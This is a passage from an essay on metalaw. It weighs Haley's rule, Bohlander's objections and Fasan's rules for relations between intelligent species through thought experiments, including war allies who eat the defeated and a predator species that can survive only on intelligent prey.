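Bohlander raises a deeper objection in *Metalaw*. If each side must do what the other wants, their duties can cancel out. Suppose a human and a visitor both want the whole pie. Under Haley's rule, the human must hand it over and the visitor must hand it back. The rule works when wishes are compatible, as with the air in the guest room, but fails when they conflict, which is when people most need a rule of fairness. Bohlander adds that there is no higher authority to settle the dispute, so the parties would have to compromise, and Haley's rule gives no guidance on how.

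Aliens may also want things that are unfair to others. Bohlander adapts an example from another lawyer, Patricia Sterns, in which humans and aliens win a war as allies. The aliens by custom enslave and eat the losers, and would be mortally offended if the humans didn't join in. Haley's rule seems to require the humans to do so. But the losers presumably have wishes too, and if those count, the rule's requirements contradict each other. To choose, the humans would have to weigh their allies' pride against the losers' lives, as equal consideration would have required from the start.

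The Austrian lawyer Ernst Fasan tried to give metalaw more content. Adam Korbitz's chapter in Vakoch's *Extraterrestrial Altruism* (2014) lists the eleven rules that Fasan published in 1970, from strongest to weakest. Under the strongest rules, nobody may demand the impossible, no species has to obey a rule if doing so would amount to suicide, and all intelligent species have equal rights. Lower-ranked rules require species to avoid harming others, repair any damage and keep agreements, and give them rights to living space and self-defence. The last rule treats helping another species as an ethical principle, not a legal duty. In 1998 Fasan cut the list to a ban on damaging another species, a right of self-defence and a right to enough living space.

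Fasan's rules improve on Haley's because they limit what anyone may ask for, so the allies' wish to eat the losers is no longer decisive. But Fasan's rules protect species, while Singer protects individuals. Bohlander also thinks the rules partly contradict each other. He warns that self-defence, combined with the priority Fasan gives to preserving a species, might justify exterminating another one.

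### A predator with no other food

If one intelligent species could live only by eating another, Fasan's second rule would excuse the predators from the duty to do no harm, because obeying that duty would be suicide. His seventh rule would let the prey fight back. Both sides would then be within their rights, and the rules wouldn't settle who should give way. Under Haley's rule, the predators would have to leave the prey alone, and the prey would have to let themselves be eaten.

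In 2008, people argued online about a fox and a rabbit with minds like ours. One participant said that the fox had no right to eat the rabbit and should find other food, and that if only rabbit could nourish the fox, it had a duty to starve. He doubted whether this would apply to a species with no sense of individuality.

An opponent replied that no fox would accept this. The fox would say that foxes are smarter and more beautiful than rabbits and need them to survive, while rabbits only cover the countryside in burrows and droppings. The first man suggested calling the fox Beverly and the rabbit Herman, and said that Beverly's brains and looks gave her no right to kill Herman. His opponent then imagined that humans could live only on rabbits, and asked whether they would have to starve to extinction. The opponent thought few people would be very troubled about killing the rabbits. He is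 probably right about ordinary rabbits, but Herman was supposed to have a mind like ours.

Someone else compared the fox to a soldier who must kill or be killed. The rabbit's defender answered that the rabbit, unlike an enemy soldier, isn't attacking, and that the fox is more like a patient who needs a new heart but may not kill somebody to get one. The other man asked how much such distinctions matter if somebody is going to die anyway.

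The number of victims matters in judging whether a predator may kill to survive. A predator that must eat one victim a week kills 2,600 over 50 years. Under equal consideration, its life would have to be worth thousands of theirs, so it would have to be something like a super-beneficiary. Drawing lots, which seemed fair when three people needed one antidote, wouldn't help the predator. If it tossed a coin with each week's victim to decide which of them lived, it would have one chance in 1,024 of surviving ten weeks.

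Equal consideration still gives an answer in this case, though a terrible one for the predators. There is little hope of finding rules that every party could reasonably accept, since no predator has much reason to accept a rule that starves it. An equal right to survive also fails if it belongs to individuals. If it belongs to species, as in Fasan's rules, a small number of predators could hunt a large population of prey forever and both species would survive, but individual prey would still be killed.

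The answer might be less terrible if the predators could eat prey that had died naturally. If the prey live for 100 years on average, a stable population of 5,200 has 52 deaths a year, enough to feed one predator. The prey might hate the idea, as many humans would, but equal consideration would require them to weigh their funeral customs against the predators' lives.
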